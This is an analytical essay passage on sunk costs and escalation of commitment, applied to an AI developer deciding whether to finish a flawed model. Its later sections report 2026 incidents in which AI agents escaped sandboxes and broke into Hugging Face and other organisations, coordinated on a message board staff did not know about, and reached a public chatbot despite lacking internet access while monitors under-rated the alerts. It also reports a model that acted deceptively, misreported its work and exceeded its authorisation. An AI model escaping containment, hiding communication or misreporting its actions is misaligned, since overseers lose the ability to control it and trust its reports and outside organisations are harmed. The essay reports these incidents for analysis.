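The most relevant evidence comes from Guenzel's *In Too Deep*, a study of American acquisitions in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and the completion of the deal, the buyer paid more for the same business. Among deals from the same year, buyers were less likely to later sell businesses whose price had risen this way. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of these price changes reduced the rate of later sales by 8–9%. Market movements after completion, which could no longer affect the price, had no such effect. The price changes were modest, so it is hard to say how managers would respond to having spent $700 million of $1 billion.

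The effect was 30–50% smaller once the chief executive who had made the purchase left, which suggests that personal responsibility explains part of it. But *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports, from eight experiments with 6,076 participants, that people also persist because of other people's sunk costs. Replacing the managers who approved a run might therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

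Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, found that people honoured sunk costs less when continuing would harm others. This is only mildly reassuring about the developer at 36%, because the expected profit would tempt it to finish even if it had no sunk costs.

### Arguments for honouring sunk costs

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people can use their dislike of wasting money to make themselves keep a resolution. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody imagines someone who finds opera tedious but wants to acquire a taste for it, so she buys a ticket to make herself go. He calls this binding, and distinguishes it from betting, in which someone buys a ticket to have the option of going. He thinks the Concorde, a supersonic airliner developed by Britain and France, was more plausibly a bet, because the governments wanted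 it only if it would be profitable.

The developer's release is also a bet. The company planned to sell the model if the safeguards worked and did not want to force itself to sell it if they failed, so Nozick's argument gives it no reason to go ahead. The argument applies better to a commitment to hold back. A company that has spent heavily on preparing to keep a promise to delay may be more reluctant to break that promise when a rival launches a product, and this may be one reason to spend the money.

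Thomas Kelly makes a bolder case in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). He rejects what he calls the conventional wisdom, which *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020) summarises as the claims that people commonly honour sunk costs and that doing so is irrational. Kelly argues that a present action can give value to a past one. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he argues that when people have made significant sacrifices for something valuable, we might reasonably prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain, and that finishing what they began can achieve this.

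In *Sunk Costs* (2004), Brian Weatherson finds this interesting but wants a fuller account of which past actions are worth redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear he would not justify his $5 million salary. Weatherson doubts that giving a failing batter more turns at bat could redeem the decision to hire him.

A project usually has to succeed to redeem past efforts, even when they deserve it. Engineers who gave up their evenings to build a model would hardly feel vindicated if it helped someone make a weapon. If the developer values redeeming their work at $100 million, provided the safeguards hold, its threshold for finishing falls from 32% to 31%. To justify finishing at 12%, redemption would have to be worth about $4.2 billion, more than twice what the company expects to earn from a successful release.

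Doody's own defence concerns reputation. Someone who abandons a project may reveal that they chose badly, and others may then be less willing to work with them. Doody thinks it is reasonable to want to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about one's past, and to continue a project for that reason, unless other considerations outweigh the desire. Other considerations clearly outweigh it for a developer with a broken safeguard, because its customers need to know about the mistake and would be among the people it was hiding the mistake from.

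Economists have a stronger argument. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that past spending can be relevant because it provides information and affects reputation, and because money and time are limited. Gwern Branwen's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a 2007 version of the argument. Heavy spending often means that a project is nearly complete, but it may also mean that the project is harder than anyone expected.

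Suppose the developer's engineers know that exactly one of ten possible repairs to the classifier will work, and that each takes a week to try. The first has a 10% chance of working. After six failures, the next has a 25% chance, so the six weeks of work are a reason to continue. Now suppose that at the outset there was only a 50% chance that one of the ten would work. After the same six failures, the chance that one of the remaining four works is 29%, which may be a reason to give up.

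In both cases the engineers should use what they have learned, as they should if another company had tried the six repairs and given them the results for free. The developer should use this information to estimate p and the remaining cost, but should still ignore the spending itself. The rule can also account for limits on money. A developer that has used up its budget may be unable to afford a replacement run, which makes its best alternative worse.

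According to *Mnemonomics*, an investor who has forgotten why he began a project may reasonably treat a large past investment as a sign that he had good reasons. In an experiment, high sunk costs normally made participants less eager to complete a project, but made them more eager when the researchers made the task harder to remember. A developer that has kept a record of its reasons can consult it instead of inferring them from what it has spent.

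Branwen adds that people who persist may learn more. He imagines a program that always picks the most promising project and never finishes one, because it is too optimistic about new ones. A developer comparing its flawed run with a new one could make the same mistake, since it hasn't had time to discover the new run's flaws. But Branwen makes this argument mainly about individuals, and a frontier developer is a big organisation. He thinks sunk costs probably are a problem in big organisations, where a project can serve the people running it while harming the organisation.

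### Costs that resemble sunk costs

People often confuse having invested a lot with having little left to invest before finishing. Biologists did this in the 1970s, according to work by Arkes and Ayton that Branwen quotes. Trivers had suggested that a parent short of resources would favour its older offspring because it had already invested more in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied that older offspring are a better prospect because they need less from then on.

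A later experiment on mice separated the two explanations. Researchers removed four pups from some mothers that had been raising eight, then introduced an intruder a few hours later. These mothers had invested more than mothers that had only ever raised four, but they defended their litters no more fiercely. Mothers that still had eight pups were fiercer.

As a developer spends money on a training run, the remaining cost falls, and so does the developer's threshold for finishing. The threshold is 60% at the start, 32% with $300 million left to spend, 28% with $200 million left, and 20% once the model is complete and only the release remains. If the developer counts harm to others, the threshold falls from 80% to 60% over the same period.

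Each step is correct by the forward-looking rule, but the rule gives anyone who wants the project to continue a reason to spend early. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who expected to have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" before opponents could challenge a plant's licence. A developer that leaves safety testing until the end of training puts itself in a similar position, because by then it would expect to profit from releasing a model whose safeguards had only a 25% chance of holding.

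Other costs and benefits also affect the threshold. The table varies one feature at a time in the example with $300 million left to spend. It does not count harm to others.

| Change to the example | Developer's threshold for finishing |
|---|---|
| No change | 32% |
| Cancelling incurs a fee of $100 million | 28% |
| Cancelling costs $150 million in lost reputation | 26% |
| The developer owes $200 million of the remaining $300 million even if it stops | 24% |
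| Stopping frees computers or an unfinished model worth $250 million for other uses | 42% |

If stopping would not cancel a bill that the developer has yet to pay, as with much of Anthropic's spending on computing, that money is as irrelevant to the decision as the $700 million. But if customers are waiting for a computer that the developer has already paid for, using it to finish the run costs the developer whatever those customers would have paid.

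An unfinished model may also be worth something. OpenAI, for example, hoped to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra. To that extent, the money spent on the model is not sunk, and the model's value is a reason to stop if the developer could not also get it by finishing.

Reputation is harder to estimate. Commenting on Weatherson's post, the economist John Quiggin suggested that the costs in many of Kelly's cases only appear to be sunk, because the money had bought a reputation that the spender could still lose. Weatherson replied that Kelly was making a stronger claim. Reputation can favour either decision. The developer would disappoint customers by cancelling the spring release, but it would probably lose more of their trust by selling them a model that then helped somebody kill people.

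By Doody's definition, a person honours a sunk cost if they would have chosen differently had they not incurred it, all else being equal. His opera-goer feels pressure to use a ticket she bought, but would stay at home if she had found it. This suggests that the developer's managers can check whether they are honouring a sunk cost by imagining that a bankrupt rival had given them the same unfinished model, test results and obligations to customers. If they would not pay $300 million to finish and release that model, they should not pay it to finish their own.

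The same reasoning applies to commitments to hold back. Suppose the developer has delayed a release for four months and lost $200 million in sales. Those losses don't justify continuing the delay once the classifier works, or releasing the model before it does. People still rely on the developer's promise to delay, and breaking it would affect them, so the promise is not a sunk cost even though it was also made in the past.

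## Why organisations persist with failing plans

Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Sunk costs are only one reason a company may do this. Its managers may also want to show that they were right to approve the plan, or they may never hear how badly it is going.

The sunk-cost effect can appear in a single choice and without any bad news, as it did among Arkes and Blumer's theatre-goers. Escalation begins with bad news and usually involves several decisions. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw, in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), says these decisions concern the fate of a whole course of action. Someone who has suffered a setback can often hope to recoup the loss by committing more, and if that fails, there is more to recoup. The hypothetical developer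 would be in this position if it paid for a repair to its classifier, testers beat the repair, and it had to decide whether to pay for another. A manager can also escalate without caring about the money already spent, for instance because cancelling the project would end her career.

### Staw's experiment and attempts to repeat it

Much of the research builds on a role-playing exercise with 240 business students, which Staw (1976) reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Each student acted as a financial executive at a company whose profits were falling. The company had $10 million to spend on research in one of its two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves and wrote their names on every page, which was meant to strengthen their sense of responsibility. Others learned that somebody else had already chosen. The students then read about the next five years. In some versions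 the chosen division had recovered, and in others it had declined further. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions.

Students were most inclined to put more money into a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. The usual explanation, self-justification, is that giving the division more money let them keep believing their first decision was sound. But students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better of the two, whereas many of those who inherited someone else's choice would have preferred the other. Those who chose for themselves may have given some of the extra money because they still held that opinion, not because they needed to defend their decision.

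Later researchers have had trouble repeating the result. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) gave people the version of the task in which their own first choice had gone badly. Some participants cut the division's funding, and the rest split the money about equally. Safranek and colleagues found little sign of the same bias in decisions about advertising and product design, across seven comparisons with 365 people. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) also tested 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Its researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable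 results afterwards.

Managers can also escalate their commitment to projects they did not start. The Johnson administration, for example, inherited American involvement in Vietnam and greatly expanded it. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary.

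These results weaken the claim that people escalate mainly to justify their own decisions. They do less to weaken the broader claim that past investment makes people persist. Roth and colleagues found a moderate average effect of past investment across 100 results. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger when the hypothetical project involved information technology.

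### Four groups of causes

Researchers often sort the causes of escalation into project, psychological, social and structural causes. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the causes proposed in earlier studies, done to see which theories explained escalation best.

Project causes are features of the plan itself, such as how much the company has spent and how close it is to finishing. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, suggest that managers respond to the expected benefits and costs of completing the project, and to the expected benefits and costs that arise only if they stop it. Managers ought to consider all four, so a project cause may be a good reason to continue. It leads to escalation when the manager misjudges one of them. For example, the developer's managers might count the revenue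 from a spring release in full but forget that cancelling the run would free computers they could rent out.

Psychological causes include self-justification and the tendency to take a poor gamble rather than accept a certain loss. Stopping a failing project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves a chance of avoiding it. An executive at the developer might therefore prefer a small chance of a successful release to a cancellation that makes the $800 million loss definite, even if continuing is worse on average.

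One social cause of persistence is the desire to save face, which Sleesman's meta-analysis concluded was a strong influence on escalation. An executive who announced a spring release date to customers has more to lose by cancelling than a colleague who supported the date privately. A company's public promises could therefore conflict, since announcing a release date makes it more embarrassing to delay, while announcing a safety commitment makes it more embarrassing to go ahead.

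Some causes are structural. Staff and suppliers come to depend on a project, budgets are built around it, and each group has its own reason to defend it. People can also soften bad news as they pass it upwards. A tester may write that she can beat the classifier in an afternoon, her manager may report "some remaining robustness work", and the executives may hear that the release is on schedule. The officials who gave final approval for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger similarly did not know how strongly engineers had objected. Executives in this position would continue even if they had no pride invested in the project, because as far as they know it is going well.

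### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, which Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied in 1993, involved several of these causes over more than twenty years. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the mid-1960s and expected it to cost about $75 million. When the company agreed to give it up in 1989, the plant had cost more than $5 billion and had never operated commercially.

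The original plan to build the Shoreham nuclear plant was reasonable, since demand for electricity was growing and nuclear power looked cheap. One of its premises failed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Federal regulators began to require detailed plans for evacuating the area around a reactor, which normally needed local government's help. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, where Shoreham stood, concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the planning. The state's governor supported the county. The plant's owner finished it anyway and kept seeking permission to run it at full power.

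By then the company had already paid for most of the plant, so the remaining cost was small compared with the value of a working reactor. That was a legitimate reason to finish only if the company had a fair chance of getting permission to operate, which the county's refusal had made doubtful. Stopping was also hard for a structural reason, because the plant had become so large relative to the company that writing it off could have bankrupted the company. The project ended when the state agreed to take over the plant and let the company recover much of its loss through higher electricity prices.

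Giving up Shoreham therefore required someone to reduce the cost of stopping. Persuading the managers that they had made a mistake would not have been enough, because they would still have been reluctant to bankrupt their company. An AI developer that borrows heavily against the expected revenue of a single model could end up in the same position.

### When persistence is reasonable

Michael Bowen, whose dissertation on escalation was *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* (1987), doubted that escalation is always an error. He argued that managers often face a dilemma because the feedback is too ambiguous to show whether the project is failing or merely having trouble. Continuing may then be reasonable, even if the project later fails.

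This objection has some force, because a failed test may be only weak evidence against a plan. In the earlier example, three failed tests cut the developer's confidence in its safeguards from 90% to 12%. If the test were much less informative, with unsound safeguards failing it 60% of the time and sound ones 40%, three failures would lower that confidence only to 73%. With $300 million left to spend, finishing pays for the developer while its confidence is above 32%, and it would take eight failures to bring it below that level. An outsider who saw the developer continue after seven failed tests would probably call it escalation, though the developer would have followed the evidence correctly.

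If the developer counts harm to others, it should stop once its confidence falls below 66%, which happens after four failures of the uninformative test. Ambiguity justifies less persistence when a mistake would harm other people.

It also makes better evidence more valuable. After five failures of the uninformative test, the developer is 54% confident of success. If it finishes and releases the model, it has a 46% chance of losing $800 million (the $300 million still to spend plus the $500 million cost of a failure). A test that settled the question before the developer spent more would avoid that loss, so it would be worth about $370 million. A company that could buy such a test for $5 million, but continued without it because the evidence was unclear, could not use Bowen's defence.

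In an experiment by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. At first some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and later everyone received bad news. Only those who had received ambiguous feedback increased their spending. This result fits Bowen's theory, but it also suggests that a period of ambiguity can make people slow to respond once the news is plainly bad. AI developers have reason to worry, since a model that can recognise tests can leave them with months of ambiguous results.

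Case studies cannot easily distinguish reasonable persistence from escalation, because researchers usually choose projects that went badly. Suppose 100 projects run into trouble, but each still has a 60% chance of success. If continuing is the right choice at those odds, all 100 should continue, and about 40 will fail. A researcher who studies only those 40 will find ignored warnings in all of them, but would find similar warnings in the 60 that succeeded. The Sydney Opera House often appears on lists of escalation cases because it ran far over budget, yet few people now wish that Australia had stopped building it.

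*Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a review by Desai and Chulkov, separates rational from irrational escalation in information-systems projects, where earlier studies had found escalation to be common. Experiments avoid selection bias by giving every participant the same news, but the decisions are usually hypothetical. Guenzel's study of acquisitions avoids this bias using real decisions.

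### What reduces escalation

Most proposed remedies try to reduce managers' need to justify themselves or to make them judge the evidence more carefully. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared these two approaches in *Deescalation Strategies*. Staw and Jerry Ross had earlier advised companies to replace a project's managers partway through, or to have one person approve the project and another decide whether to continue it. They also recommended telling competent managers that a failed decision had been sensible at the time, so that the managers would feel free to abandon it.

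Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. Participants imagined that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Half learned that they had authorised the spending themselves, and half that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied whether the feedback praised or criticised the original decision.

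Spending $40,000 to try to recover $100,000 is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40%. At 20%, the firm would lose $20,000 on average by continuing. The researchers also asked each participant for the lowest chance at which they would continue.

| Who authorised the spending | Feedback on that decision | Chose to continue at 20% | Lowest acceptable chance, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
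| The participant | Good judgment | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The participant | Poor judgment | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor | Good judgment | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgment | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Changing the manager made little difference overall. Half of those who had authorised the spending chose to continue, compared with 45% of those who had inherited it. Replacing the original manager helped only in comparison with keeping one whom the firm had praised. Such reassurance made the original managers more willing to continue, though Staw and Ross had expected it to make them less willing.

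Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep its original managers and present disappointing results to them in a negative way. Their own figures give a reason to doubt this, because the new managers' average threshold was almost exactly the correct 40%, while criticised managers demanded 49% and would have abandoned some projects worth finishing. Criticism may also teach managers to hide bad news, which this experiment did not test. Staw and Ross hoped to address that problem by rewarding honest reports. The researchers also changed the wording of the choice along with the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

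Other evidence on changing the decision-maker is mixed too. The best evidence from real decisions is probably Guenzel's finding that the effect shrank, but did not disappear, once the responsible chief executive left. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to replicate Staw's experiment, describes the results of a 2022 study of changing responsibility, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, as mixed. For the hypothetical developer, a reviewer who did not approve the training run is still worth having, since the review costs little compared with $200 million. But the reviewer would need to hear from the testers directly, or the softened reports that misled the original managers would mislead the reviewer too.

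Setting a limit beforehand settles what will count as failure before anyone has a reason to reinterpret the result. For example, the developer could decide in advance to cancel the spring release if testers can still beat the classifier on 1 February. The limit doesn't help if the managers who set it can quietly move it. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's finding that people did not escalate after clear feedback gives some indirect support to setting limits in advance.

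### Escalation in language models

None of these studies measured escalation inside an AI company, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments about IT projects. Unlike the firms in this research, AI companies can ask their own models whether to continue. Whether that helps depends partly on whether the models also tend to persist with failing plans.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's task for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and ran 6,500 trials in four designs. The first design, with 2,000 trials, stayed closest to the original. In half the trials, the model chose which division would get the first $10 million, and the prompt warned that its job depended on sound judgment. In the other half, a predecessor had chosen. After good results, the model gave the chosen division about $14 million of the next $20 million in both cases.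 After bad results, it gave an average of $4.65 million if it had made the choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. This small difference is the reverse of Staw's result with people, who gave more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

In the second design, also with 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. In the 500 trials where that investment had failed and the vice-president wanted to put more money into the same division, the model never supported the plan. The other results are harder to interpret. When the vice-president proposed moving money out of the failing division, the researchers recorded support in only 12.6% of trials. This could mean that the model usually opposed a sensible change. The figure could instead measure support for escalation, but then other figures from the same experiment make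 little sense.

In the third design, two copies of the model discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages, always after the first choice had failed. In 249 trials, one copy was a vice-president who made the final decision and the other was an assistant who could only advise. These pairs escalated 46.2% of the time. In 251 trials, the two copies were peers who had to decide jointly, and they escalated 99.2% of the time. When the model had decided alone in the same situation, it had never given the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. Perhaps each copy treated the other's agreement as a further reason to continue, but the experiment did not test why the pairs behaved differently.

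The reported numbers for this third design also conflict. Barkett and colleagues give the consumer division's average share as 46% for the unequal pairs and 99% for the peers. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the combined average should be about 73%, but the paper reports 49%. Until somebody resolves this conflict or repeats the experiment, the 99.2% figure is a reason to test groups of models for escalation, but not a reliable estimate of how often they escalate.

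The last design applied what the researchers call compound pressure. In 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed a now-declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his reputation and job were at risk, he was going through a divorce, and he had a child's university fees to pay. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the failing division 69% on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials. There was no comparison group without these pressures. An executive whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, so the model may have correctly predicted what he would do. The result would then reflect conflicting interests and good role-playing more than mistaken judgment.

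The 6,500 trials give precise averages, but they all used the same model, now an old one, so they do not show that other models would behave the same way. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models on a set of judgment biases that included sunk cost. All three showed some bias, and prompts meant to reduce it made their judgments slightly worse. The results combine sunk cost with other biases, so they do not show how strong it was by itself. Still, a developer should not assume that telling a model to ignore past spending will fix the problem.

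If these patterns hold for newer models, how a developer asks for advice could matter as much as which model it asks. A model that sees only the test results, the remaining cost and the alternatives is in roughly the same position as o4-mini deciding alone. A group of agents that has worked on the training run for months, with instructions describing the company's hopes for it, is closer to the conditions that produced escalation. The hypothetical developer could ask both. If the model advised stopping and the agents advised continuing, the managers should ask the agents what they know about the project that the model does not. Agreement would be less informative if both used the same underlying model, since they would probably make many of the same errors.

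## Training runs and releases stopped in 2026

Experiments on escalation usually ask people to imagine a failing project. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide whether to stop real ones after their models exceeded their permitted limits in training and testing. OpenAI paused training twice, cancelled a release, and released another model, GPT-6 Astra, on different terms than planned. Anthropic paused part of its training.

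### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack began on 11 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

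OpenAI might have found out earlier. Its employees told a security conference in early August that the agents had spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that staff hadn't known about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The technical report came out three weeks later, and the main finding in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was that there had been earlier signs of trouble. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, interprets it to mean that staff who saw some of these signs decided not to interfere, halt work or tell their superiors. If so, the bad news had not reached the executives who could have stopped the tests, so their decision to continue was not an escalation of commitment.

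OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, once the company knew, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned RL run for longer.

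Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause, which eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls "narrower than the word implies". OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks began, according to Shepparton News.

OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the largest run, but its August announcement did not specify how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new precautions, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

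Sam Altman told TIME that the decision to pause was not about a single incident, and that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", eWeek reports. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* reproduces a statement in which he wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI paused without any rival promising to do the same, and while it was preparing to list its shares.

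### Anthropic's pause of higher-risk environments

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. On 31 August, it disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic could keep training its models in lower-risk environments.

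Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had also got out of their tests and breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't tell from these totals which model is safer without knowing how often AISI tested each one.

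Pausing only the higher-risk environments is sensible if a developer can tell which ones they are, because it stops the work that depends on the failed premise and lets the rest continue. But OpenAI's experience suggests that developers can misjudge which environments are riskier. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs because it considered them the riskiest, but the break-in came from an evaluation.

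### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training had to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it got through to a public chatbot and asked for help. According to Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima*, a Croatian news report, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour about 15 minutes after the model received an outside answer, and a person picked up the alert three minutes later. The system should then have stopped the run automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

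A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause any activity that triggered one of its most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If staff had applied this rule, the run would have stopped about 45 minutes after the model got its answer, at least an hour and a half sooner than it did. They may not have applied it because they misread the alert. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services, and that its monitoring had rated some of them too low in severity. Sometimes, when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that it had not got out at all.

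OpenAI considered the incident much less serious than some earlier ones, but important because it happened after the company had tightened its security. The August restart had depended on two premises, that the new controls would keep models offline and that staff could quickly stop any model that got out. Both failed within 23 days of the restart.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. It planned to resume after confirming that the flaw was fixed and running further targeted tests. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved, so it gave up at least some of the work it had already done.

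During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the results. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them. A harder undetected route might still exist, as might an easy one that the monitors would detect.

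Some reports, including the news-agency copy in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September. This is almost certainly an error, because the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which fits a start on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also gives 20 September.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

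OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but dropped the plan in late September because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint adds that it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to the company's safety standards. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the 20 September incident.

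Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work. Jain said the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, but that greater persistence can lead a model to do things that nobody authorised. OpenAI described similar behaviour in an earlier model, which often kept trying when it met a restriction and even looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Models before that one would have stopped and gone back to the user.

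Of the four decisions, this one most resembles the hypothetical developer's choice about its spring release. OpenAI had a nearly finished model and had already paid most of the cost, so it could have expected to profit from a release even if it had fairly low confidence that the model was safe. But cancelling probably cost less than this suggests, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month and OpenAI hoped to keep using the new model's base. Another public failure so soon after the Hugging Face break-in might also have been very expensive. The decision is therefore consistent with both concern for other people and OpenAI's commercial interest.

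The table compares the four decisions.

| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, by 31 August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise that failed | Sandboxes would contain agents under test | Tests would not affect real organisations | Tighter controls would keep models offline, and staff could quickly stop one that got out | The model would stay within its authorisation and report its actions accurately |
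| Evidence | Break-in at Hugging Face | Breaches of three organisations | A model reached a public chatbot | Internal safety tests |
| Time taken to stop | Nine days from the start of the attack until OpenAI identified its agents, and weeks after the first warning signs | Unclear, but the breaches dated back to April | About 2.5 hours for the run | Unclear, but before release |
| What stopped | RL on models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, for 11 days | The October release |
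| What went on | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Presumably training in lower-risk environments | Security tests using agents | Planned work on the same base model |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Condition for resuming | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment | Unclear | Flaw fixed and further tests completed | None for this version |

### The altered release of GPT-6 Astra

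OpenAI kept its plan to release GPT-6 Astra but changed what most customers would get. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

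The company acted more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. This was reasonable, because waiting for confirmation would have meant developing a possibly Critical model under weaker safeguards during those weeks. The company also had less room to argue about whether to act, because its framework already set out the required response.

The finding undermined the premise that OpenAI could safely offer Astra with the safeguards it used for less capable models. OpenAI needed that premise to give everyone the model's full cyber abilities, but not to sell the model for other work. It therefore began the release on 3 September with Astra's most advanced cyber features limited to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through a programme for defensive security work. Restricting features was less useful for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds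 its authority and misreports what it did could cause trouble in almost any task.

OpenAI had evidence that the new safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards still had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. In each test, the model had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

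UK AISI found the opposite pattern in its simulations, where a pre-release version of Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on software that other organisations rely on. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI had also run its own test without cyber safeguards, so the classifiers do not explain why the two tests' results differ.

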